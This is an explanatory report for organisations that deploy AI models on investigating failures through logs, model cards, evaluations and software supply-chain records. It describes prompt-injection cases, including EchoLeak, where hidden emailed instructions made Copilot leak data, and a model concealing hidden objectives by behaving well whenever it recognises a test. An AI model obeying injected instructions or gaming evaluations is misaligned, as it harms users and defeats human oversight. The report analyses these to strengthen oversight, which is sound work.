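### Finding the cause when an agent fails

An agent that handles a whole claim might read the customer's emails, look up the policy and issue a payment, so something can go wrong at many more points. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts accident investigation methods from fields such as aviation to this problem and divides the causes of an incident into three kinds.

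- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings. A customer service agent that normally looks up a person's orders might give generic advice because it has reached its limit on lookups.
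- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent does with its information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

An incident often has more than one kind of cause. If a hidden command on a web page makes an agent send out private data, the page is a contextual factor, weak filtering in the scaffolding is a system factor, and obeying the command is a cognitive error.

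To examine system factors, an investigator needs the system prompt, logs from each part of the scaffolding, documentation of the training and a change log for every new version. To examine contextual factors, the investigator needs the user's prompts, the web pages or documents the agent read, and details of its tools, including their versions, errors and state before and after use. Cognitive errors show up mainly in the reasoning traces and the agent's actions, which also help in examining system and contextual factors.

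Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases. They do not specify which records each party should keep, but in practice each would hold those for the systems it runs. An insurer that built its own agent on another company's model would have the scaffolding logs and tool records, while the model provider would have the training documentation and its own log of changes. For a serious incident, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the same model version in the same environment, on the developer's premises if necessary. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention.

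The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The authors could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for the user's own request or had recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. A company would need to know which it was to judge whether Microsoft's repair is adequate. The authors say investigators need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out.

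The framework is less suited to the insurer's problem because the paper defines system factors as aspects of an agent that stay the same across uses, while a faulty router that spoils one request in 125 affects some uses and not others. The recommended records include timestamps and identifiers for system components, but the paper doesn't mention routing, so a deployer that borrows the list should add it. Reasoning traces also need some caution because, as the paper notes, a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

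Even complete records can be hard to piece together. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's instructions come partly from the scaffolding and partly from the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They write about benchmarks, but deployers face the same difficulty. They also show that a record of the final result is not enough, since two coding agents may fail the same task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the code. For rare and harmful acts like the deletion, they advise searching the logs broadly, because people can quickly dismiss false alarms.

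### The log that exposed a breach at Microsoft

The victims of a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email were in much the same position as a model provider's customers, though the breach did not involve AI. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and whom several investigators linked to China, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The Board, a US government body, examined the evidence for its findings by interviewing 20 organisations and experts.

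The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the breach in June 2023 through alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its own staff had written to monitor a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only with a premium licence. The alerts could have been harmless, as earlier ones had been, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Few other customers with the log analysed it in any detail.

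The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft told it on 23 June that the hackers had taken data two days earlier, but later logs showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the victims, but this recorded only events from that point on. It also gave Commerce portions of its other logs. The Board found that these logs were too incomplete for a full assessment. Britain's cybersecurity agency had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity, because the British victims had no detailed logs either. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

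Microsoft's own records had gaps too. In September 2023 it said that the hackers had most probably found the key in a "crash dump", a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the explanation until March 2024. A deployer should therefore ask which records support the cause stated in a postmortem, even if the postmortem sounds confident.

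The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and make the logs available for at least six months at no extra charge. In March 2024, the Board wrote that Microsoft had charged for its detailed logs "until recently". A model provider could similarly return, with every response, a code for the server group and configuration that produced it. Customers would then already have the routing record when a fault was found.

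### Why a log is not proof

The Commerce Department's experience shows that a log can lack an event because nobody recorded it, and that the holder may share only portions of the log. The holder or an intruder can also alter the log afterwards. Three protections against alteration are common, and a deployer should know what each one rules out.

An append-only log lets users add entries but not change or delete existing ones. This prevents users and agents with ordinary permissions from altering or erasing the record of their actions, but it doesn't stop an administrator who can replace the whole storage system. Anthropic's record of staff access to retained conversations seems to have this sort of protection, since the company calls it "tamper-proof" and writes that reviewers cannot suppress or modify it. That is stated evidence about the reviewers only, so a customer can't tell from it whether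 somebody with more authority could change the log.

A hash-chained log makes changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is entry number n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 17, h₁₇ and every later fingerprint no longer match. But a company that controls the whole chain can change the entry and recalculate those fingerprints. It can also delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid.

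Both tricks fail if an outsider already holds the latest fingerprint. If the provider sends one to an auditor or its customers every night, it cannot later rewrite earlier entries without detection. An outside copy of the full log also protects against loss, since a fingerprint can show that entries have changed but cannot restore them. The outside holder must be independent, because a copy in another account with the same administrators adds very little protection.

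Fingerprints can also help with the provider's objection that its logs contain other customers' data. The provider can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The provider can then prove that the log contains the entry for one of the insurer's requests by revealing that entry and a few other fingerprints, about 20 for a log of a million requests, without showing the insurer anyone else's text.

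These methods can't correct a false entry or reveal an event that nobody logged. If a server records the wrong configuration, the chain preserves the mistake. The best check for missing entries is to compare records that two parties kept separately. If the insurer has 50,000 request identifiers and the provider's log contains only 49,700 of them, the provider needs to explain why the other 300 are missing.

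### What a deployer should keep

The insurer cannot control what its provider records, but it can save the following for every request:

1. the full prompt as its software sent it, with the system prompt and settings
2. the full answer, with any reasoning or error message that came back
3. the times of sending and receipt, with the time zone
4. the host, the region, the model name requested, the model name returned and the request identifier
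5. the claim concerned, and what the software or staff did with the answer
6. for an agent, every use of a tool with its result, the permissions the agent had, and the state of anything it changed, before and after

A year is a sensible minimum for keeping logs, since serious failures have taken months to come out. At 10 kilobytes a request, the insurer's log would grow by about 13 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. The bigger problem is the risk of holding so much personal information, so the insurer should encrypt the log, restrict access and delete old entries on schedule. It should suspend deletion as soon as a provider announces a fault. A hospital that cannot keep a second copy of patients' notes can save everything except the text, plus a fingerprint of each prompt and answer. With the fingerprints, it could later confirm that a particular note was the one it sent,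 but it could not recover a lost note.

People and agents should not be able to edit the log of their own work, and the insurer's outside auditor can hold the log's daily fingerprint. Before anyone relies on the log, someone should pick a claim from three months ago and try to find its request, answer and identifier.

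## Model cards and published evaluations

The insurer can use its log to see how the model sorted a claim in August, but not whether the model was doing worse than usual. For that it needs a measurement of the model's normal performance, and providers publish their measurements mostly in model cards. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed these in 2019 as short documents on a model's intended use, limits and test results. Today's system cards also cover the safety filters and other software around a model, and can be much longer. According to Abraham and Bucknall, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has 40 pages and gives safety scores for several variants of the model in each category of harmful request. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages and compares the model with earlier ones.

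### What a card can settle

A model card is a dated statement from before the failure, so it is most useful when a provider's account changes. If a provider says after a fault that its model was always weak on long documents, a customer can check whether the card mentioned this. Cards also help when they correct errors in earlier reporting, as xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did, because anyone who relied on the old figure can find out.

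A card is less help with most other questions. Its safety tests cover areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and child safety, not how well a model distinguishes a burst pipe from a fraud. They also describe the model on the day of the test, whereas the insurer wants to know about the system that answered on 30 August. To apply the card's results to that day, the insurer would need a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken, checkable link from the model that the provider evaluated to the model that answered a given request.

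### Nine providers and a missing link

Abraham and Bucknall looked for that link by scoring nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. They scored seven hosts, such as Bedrock and Azure, on four separate questions. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not rescore the companies.

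The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Six of the seven hosts earned three of their four points. The individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use version names or dates in model identifiers | 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
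| Compare safety results between versions | 6 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 |
| Record safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot behind it | 0 |

The companies test their models and publish a good deal about the results, but they leave out the information that would connect those results to a customer's requests.

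GPT-5 is the paper's main example. Suppose a bank's log shows that gpt-5-2025-08-07 answered a request, and the bank wants to know how that snapshot did in OpenAI's safety tests. The model card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated snapshot either label refers to. The bank could reasonably guess that the card describes the earliest snapshot, but couldn't confirm this from the card. It also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied during the tests, because OpenAI writes those policies for the whole service, not for particular model versions.

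DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, and over 19 months the model behind it changed through ten documented releases. An evaluation of any one release is weak evidence about the others. The paper rightly uses the case as evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same. But DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, so they were not silent updates by the paper's own definition. A deployer could look up which release had probably answered a request if it had logged the time of the request, but not if it had saved only the model name.

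Anthropic comes closest to providing a complete chain of evidence from the evaluated model to the deployed one. Its recent model IDs refer to fixed snapshots, and the Opus 4.7 card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't use that score as a baseline because it may come from a model no customer ever used.

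The zero in the last row of the table depends on how strictly one reads the question. The paper's written definition requires that an outsider be able to match a response to the right evaluation using public information. A customer who gets back the ID for Opus 4.7 can find the Opus 4.7 card, so Anthropic arguably deserves some credit. But in explaining the score, Abraham and Bucknall require proof that the served weights, system prompt and filters match the evaluated ones. No provider offers that proof for a closed model, although the host Replicate shows that part of it is possible by identifying each version with a fingerprint of its contents.

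The scorecard has other weaknesses. Nobody has measured whether a second rater would give the same scores. In the text, four of the nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the code printed beside it records three, an error the audit should have caught. The average divides every company's points by 37, although two companies without a chatbot could earn only 35. Correcting this raises the average to 45.0 per cent, which changes nothing important. The main weakness is that the scores measure what outsiders can see. Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, and a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records that a customer could ask for.

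### Which changes a provider should have to report

Laws and codes often require a provider to report or re-test after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining the term precisely enough to cover a new filter or router. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark results past a set threshold, alters what the model refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous ability that it lacked. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
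- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a safety filter, the routing policy or the amount of computing allowed for each answer. The provider must disclose the change within a fixed time.

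The component trigger would be the most useful to a deployer investigating a fault. It would have covered Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to lower the default reasoning in Claude Code, and probably the load-balancing change that worsened the routing error in August 2025. It might have missed the change that exposed the compiler bug, because the proposal's list of components doesn't include the code that picks each token. Even if the trigger had covered that change, Anthropic would presumably have logged it as a fix. Still, an insurer whose error rate rose in the last week of August could have looked up what had changed that week and asked about it.

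The drift trigger is the only one of the three triggers suited to unintended faults. It works only if somebody runs the prompts often enough and notices the shift, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed all three bugs in 2025. The proposal's numerical thresholds are illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might tune their systems to known tests while behavior outside those tests drifts. They suggest changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders secret tests. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

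### Rankings of openness

A hospital or bank might prefer a ready-made ranking to reading nine companies' documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

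The final average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. The evidence that companies became less willing to take part is better. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent in 2024.

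The December 2025 edition is the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey, also records a decline in transparency in 2025, but this appears to be the same finding. It adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. That seems to conflict with the fact that seven of the nine providers publish safety results. The most likely explanation is that companies publish the results of their own tests, which a customer can't easily compare with other companies' results.

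Only a handful of the Index's indicators would matter much after a failure. They ask whether the company discloses:

- how it versions and retires the model
- a change log
- the numerical precision at which customers receive the model through its five main channels
- major security incidents involving the model
- incidents of misuse

None of the 100 points covers serving faults, so a company could get full marks without publishing anything about a bug like Anthropic's routing error. The point for having a change log also offers limited reassurance, since eight of the nine companies in the Silent Updates scorecard had a change log but only three or four used it to record changes in behaviour.

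These rankings depend heavily on what their makers decide to count. AI21 Labs came third in the Index with 66 points, but eighth of nine in the Silent Updates scorecard. OpenAI came top of the scorecard on points, but was one of the two lowest of the six companies that the Index has scored in all three editions. The Index gives 34 of its 100 points for information about how a company built its model, including how much water it used in training, which matters for other reasons but won't help a hospital find out why its summaries got worse. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for, and the average was 64 per cent. A deployer should look up the few indicators relevant to its own problem and ignore the total.

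### Claims that testing supports poorly

Even if a provider's card described exactly the model that answered, some of the card's claims might still lack adequate support. Seth and Sankarapu argue in their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. The usual evidence is behavioural, meaning testers give the model tasks and watch what it does. But a model that conceals an objective during tests would leave the same record as a model that has none.

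The paper calls a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if it goes further than its evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face breach had no impact on customers' data is fragile because no customer can check it.

The "audit gap" is the difference between the level of access that a law or guideline's accepted evidence assumes and the lower level that independent verifiers can get. The levels run from querying the model, to reading documents about it and seeing some of its internal activity, to holding its weights and training data, and finally to having the powers of a state. Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks this way and found none whose claims outsiders could fully verify.

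The ratings are the weakest part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu list behavioural tests and documents as the evidence accepted under California's SB 53, and outside evaluators can already get both through voluntary arrangements. By the paper's formal definition, there should be no gap. They still give SB 53 their worst rating because, they argue, such evidence can't support the law's claims about catastrophic risk. They may be right, but that objection is about what the evidence proves rather than who has access to it. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text.

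The central argument doesn't depend on the ratings, and it is strong when an agent can recognise tests. Suppose a bank tests an agent on 500 tasks and sees no misbehaviour. If the agent had an ordinary flaw that appeared in 2 per cent of tasks, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000, so the bank can be fairly sure that no such flaw exists. But an agent that recognised every test and behaved well each time would also pass all 500, and the bank could not use the clean result to distinguish it from a harmless one.

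The argument weakens if the agent sometimes fails to recognise a test. If it fails to recognise one test in 100 and misbehaves every time it does, 500 tests have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing it. If it misbehaves in only one in 20 of the tests it fails to recognise, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. "Cannot verify" is therefore too strong as a general rule. The value of a clean result depends on how well the model recognises tests and how often it would misbehave when it doesn't recognise them, and a system card would have to give evidence on both.

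The most persuasive reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that regulators never asked for proof. Aviation and medical regulators accept a documented process and a bound on the risk because certainty is unattainable, and an AI law that requires testing and incident reports may set the same standard. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be "partly by design", but they answer that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, while nothing comparable limits an AI model. They add that the laws' wording implies more assurance than the process provides. The reply seems right about what the laws require, but it is less reassuring to an institution that has just seen an agent misbehave and must decide whether to switch it on again.

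Looking inside the model could help. In one experiment that the paper cites, teams with tools for analysing a model's internals were better at discovering its hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. In another, a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent verifier would try to reproduce such results inside a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think this is practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. They also accept that a probe can work reliably without measuring what matters for safety, so this evidence could prove fragile too.

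A deployer of a closed model can't run any of these tests itself. If the provider writes that tests "found no hidden objectives", the deployer should treat this as a claim about the tests, not about the model, and limit what the agent can do, for instance by capping its payments. The insurer's claims sorter is an easier case. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are sufficient for narrow questions such as bias, robustness or whether a model can do a task, and whether a model can sort claims into three queues is one of those questions.

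### Results worth requesting

For those narrow questions, the deployer's problem is usually that the published results lack detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for what a provider should report about an evaluation. It has 28 criteria, which the team revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of the criteria would suit any test, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a provider could meet all of them with a bad test, as long as readers could tell that it was bad.

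*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard that all three writers had worked on. The companies had published the reports in spring 2025, before the standard existed. At least one report met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, fully or in part, but no single evaluation came close to that. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how testers had prompted the model, or a result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Google gave error ranges for a virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two companies gave experts' scores but no error ranges.

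The same virology test shows how a summary score can hide a difference. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to find every correct answer. On that harder version, which also had slightly different questions, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The first format may have been too easy to reveal a difference between them. An insurer that hears after a fault that its model's score is "unchanged" should consider whether the test could have shown a change.

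Under STREAM, companies should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. If OpenAI had done this for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, covering expert testing as well as benchmarks, customers might have read that some testers found the new model slightly off.

Because McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for new models, a deployer investigating a failure has to add to it. This is what the insurer should request:

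| Information | Why the insurer needs it | In STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, host and region | A result for another version or host may not apply | Version only |
| System prompt, safety filters, reasoning level and numerical precision | Each can change the answers under the same model name | In part: safety measures and how testers prompted the model |
| Results from before the fault, during it and after the repair | A single score can't show a change | No |
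| Number of test items, how the provider chose them, and examples | Shows whether the test resembles the insurer's claims | Yes |
| Number of runs and the error range | Separates a real change from chance | Yes |
| Method of marking and, if a model did it, how often people agreed | A faulty marker can hide a faulty model | Yes |
| Every answer, including the failures | Shows which kinds of claim went wrong | No, one example is enough |
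| The result that would count as failure, fixed in advance | Stops the provider from choosing a standard it has already met | Yes |

A provider may object that publishing its test questions would spoil them, since later models could learn the answers from the internet. McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to withhold sensitive details if an independent party has seen them and confirms this in the report. The objection hardly applies to the insurer, because the best questions are invented claims that it can supply itself.

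*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes tying test results to one particular deployment, defined by the model and its version, the platform that runs it, its tools, its permissions and the person responsible. Each profile would have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, including any change to the model that could alter the behaviour tested. This would stop a bank from relying on results for a system it no longer runs. But a bank can't cancel a profile over a change it doesn't know about, such as a silent update. As a partial remedy, a footnote suggests letting every profile lapse after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information.

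### Running the same tests again

After a repair, a provider may well announce that its model now scores 91 per cent. The insurer learns much more if the provider reruns an agreed test on both the faulty and the repaired system. Suppose the two companies agreed before the fault on 500 invented claims, each with a known correct queue. The provider runs all 500 through both configurations. The faulty one sends 440 claims to the correct queue (88 per cent), and the repaired one sends 455 (91 per cent).

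The insurer can't conclude much from those two percentages alone. If they are treated as results from separate samples of 500, the 95 per cent error range for the difference runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the fault may have done no harm. If the provider also hands over the individual answers, the insurer can see that 20 claims went from wrong to right, five went from right to wrong, and the other 475 came out the same way both times. Chance alone would move about as many claims in one direction as in the other, and would produce a split this uneven only about four times in 1,000. The range for the improvement narrows to between 1 and 5 points. The same 1,000 answers now give the insurer good evidence that the fault made the sorting worse.

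The insurer can also use the individual answers to decide which real claims to review first. If 17 of the 20 test claims corrected by the fix had long repair estimates attached, adjusters can start with the real claims from August that had long attachments. The five claims that the model newly gets wrong also need attention, since the fix may have caused a new problem.

The provider has to send the test directly through the faulty configuration. If the insurer had run its 500 claims on the live service while 0.8 per cent of requests were going to the wrong servers, only about four claims would have reached those servers, too few to change the score noticeably.

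Sometimes the provider can't recreate the fault, as happened to Anthropic with the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. The insurer can then compare the repaired system with a run it saved before the fault began, so it has good reason to save one when it first adopts a model. If the provider has retired the old snapshot, another host may still offer it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS listed it on Bedrock until 10 September. The host's filters and settings may differ, so the insurer should treat that comparison as rough.

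If the provider does a run on its own machines, the results remain stated evidence even if it hands over every answer, because the insurer has to take its word for which system produced them. But the insurer can do the run on the repaired service itself, through its usual account and host, and check the provider's figures against its own. It should keep perhaps 100 of its invented claims secret, in case the provider has adjusted the model to the ones it knows. At one cent a claim, running all 500 costs $5.

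## Component lists, hashes and signatures from the software supply chain

Rerunning old tests can show that a repaired model sorts claims correctly again, but not which weights and software the provider has installed. Buyers of ordinary software have a similar problem because they seldom see how a supplier built the program they run. Two disasters led them to ask for better records, and a deployer can try asking its model provider for the same records.

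### What software buyers ask for

In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had got into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion product manages computer networks. The hackers had inserted a back door into Orion's updates before SolarWinds signed them, so up to 18,000 customers received malicious code with a valid signature. A year later, a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a free Java component that programs use to write logs, and it let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log one specially written line of text. Many companies struggled to find out whether they had Log4j, because it came inside other companies' products, often several layers down.

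A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It gives each component's name, version, producer and identifier, and shows which components depend on which others. A company that has an SBOM for every product can search them all for a flawed version of Log4j in minutes. Most suppliers use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk, for example because it never runs the flawed part. The supplier can explain this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) notice, which identifies the product and the flaw and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. The notice saves customers from investigating flaws that don't put the product at risk, but they have to take the supplier's word for the status.

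A component list would not have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because the hackers added it during the build. Buyers therefore also ask for a signed build record, which links the finished file to the source code, the build steps and the machine that ran them. The open standard in-toto provides a format for these records, and another, SLSA, grades how hard they are to forge. SLSA's lowest build level requires only that the record exist, while level 3 requires the build service to keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps, so that an attacker who controls those steps cannot use the keys to sign a false record.

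An outsider can check a supplier's statement about its own build by building the program again from the same source and comparing the two files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, came out identical.

The self-attestation is the weakest of these records because its only evidence is the supplier's own statement. It is a signed form in which the supplier declares that it follows secure practices, such as protecting its build machines.

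### US federal rules in 2026

For a few years, US federal agencies had to collect such declarations before using certain software. According to *Software De-Simplified*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the government created a standard form for them under a 2021 executive order, after the SolarWinds attack.

The White House budget office, OMB, ended the obligation on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB's director dismissed the earlier rules as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides what assurance to demand from suppliers. They may still use the form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software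 Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the memo as a move away from uniform rules.

Buyers lose little evidence without the form, since it contained only the supplier's own assurances. The loss of a common rule may matter more, because a small agency now has to negotiate alone for what every supplier previously had to provide.

In a footnote to the memo, OMB advises agencies that want SBOMs for a cloud platform to require the supplier to provide one for the "runtime production environment", meaning the software actually serving customers. This footnote is more useful to customers of a hosted model than the rest of the memo, and the insurer could copy the requirement into its own contract.

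In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in 13 other countries set out what an SBOM should now contain. They added a hash for each component and a signature for the whole list. They also want whoever writes the list to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding, which gives a customer something definite to ask about. The document creates no legal requirements. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation, but they don't have to publish it.

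### How complete the lists are

Two large studies from 2026 suggest that CISA is too optimistic about the accuracy of SBOM data. CISA's document says the data has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six common tools on 3,287 open-source projects and compared the component lists they produced. On average, two tools agreed on only 8 to 13 per cent of packages, depending on the programming language. One tool lowered this average somewhat because it found almost nothing in many projects, but even the pair that agreed best in each language agreed on only 33 to 64 per cent. For 100 Python projects, the researchers also drew up a reference list of packages. The best tool found 58.5 per cent of them, and it produced a usable list for only 36 of the projects. A year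 later, new versions of the tools agreed no better.

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, examined 10,000 component lists generated by GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. None met the US government's 2021 minimum because all left out the suppliers' names. Missing versions are a more serious gap for security. Only 41.4 per cent of the lists for Java projects, and 29.9 per cent of those for Python projects, gave a version for every direct dependency. When a package has no version, GitHub's tool also omits everything that package depends on. A copy of Log4j several dependencies down could therefore be missing, and a company that searched the list for it would wrongly conclude that its software was safe.

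Both studies tested automatic tools on public source code. A supplier that generates its list while building the product knows which components went in, so its list may be much better. The buyer should therefore check which tool produced the list and at what stage. CISA's new minimum includes fields for both. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, so the buyer shouldn't rely on it to judge whether the list is complete.

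### Component lists for AI

CISA has argued since 2023 that AI models belong in software bills of materials (SBOMs) because AI is software, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Two SBOM formats now cover AI: CycloneDX added fields for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Both can hold much of what a model card contains, in a form that software can search.

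Governments have since tried to agree on the contents through voluntary guidance. In June 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a general outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, hosted by Germany's BSI (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with a detailed list of minimum elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the list should give an identifier, a version, the date of the latest update, the producer, known limitations, any earlier model from which it derives, and a hash of the weights or other model files. The list should also name the outside services that the system calls.

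A hash in this list could partly restore the link between model cards and served models. If a provider published the same hash in its model card and in the bill of materials for its production service, a customer would at least know that the provider claimed to be serving the weights it had evaluated.

The AI fields are often empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, covering the 97,940 of nearly three million public models on Hugging Face that had more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, but information on limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was sparse or missing. The required fields mostly identify the document and the model, so a tool can fill them in without anyone describing how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues call the same pattern in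 ordinary SBOMs an "illusion of completeness".

For the insurer, the part about ordinary software may be more useful than the AI fields. CISA recommends a new list with every new version, so a provider that did this would have a dated series of lists. Those lists could have shown Anthropic's late August 2025 change to the code that picks tokens, if the company had listed that code as a component with its own version number. The new load-balancing settings might not have appeared, because an SBOM may leave out files that contain no code.

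### Hashing and signing a weights file

Some deployers download a model instead of renting one. A hospital, for example, might run an open-weight model on its own machines so that patients' notes never leave the building. Because the hospital has the files, it can check much more than the insurer can.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with several kinds of key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the project's own free signing service, with which the process goes as follows:

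1. The provider's signing program reads each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It computes a hash of each one, typically with a function called SHA-256. A file of any size gives a result of 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters.
2. The program puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
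3. The provider's employee, or its automated training system, proves its identity to Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity and expires after just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest with the matching private key. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
5. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where anyone can later see that this identity signed something at this time.
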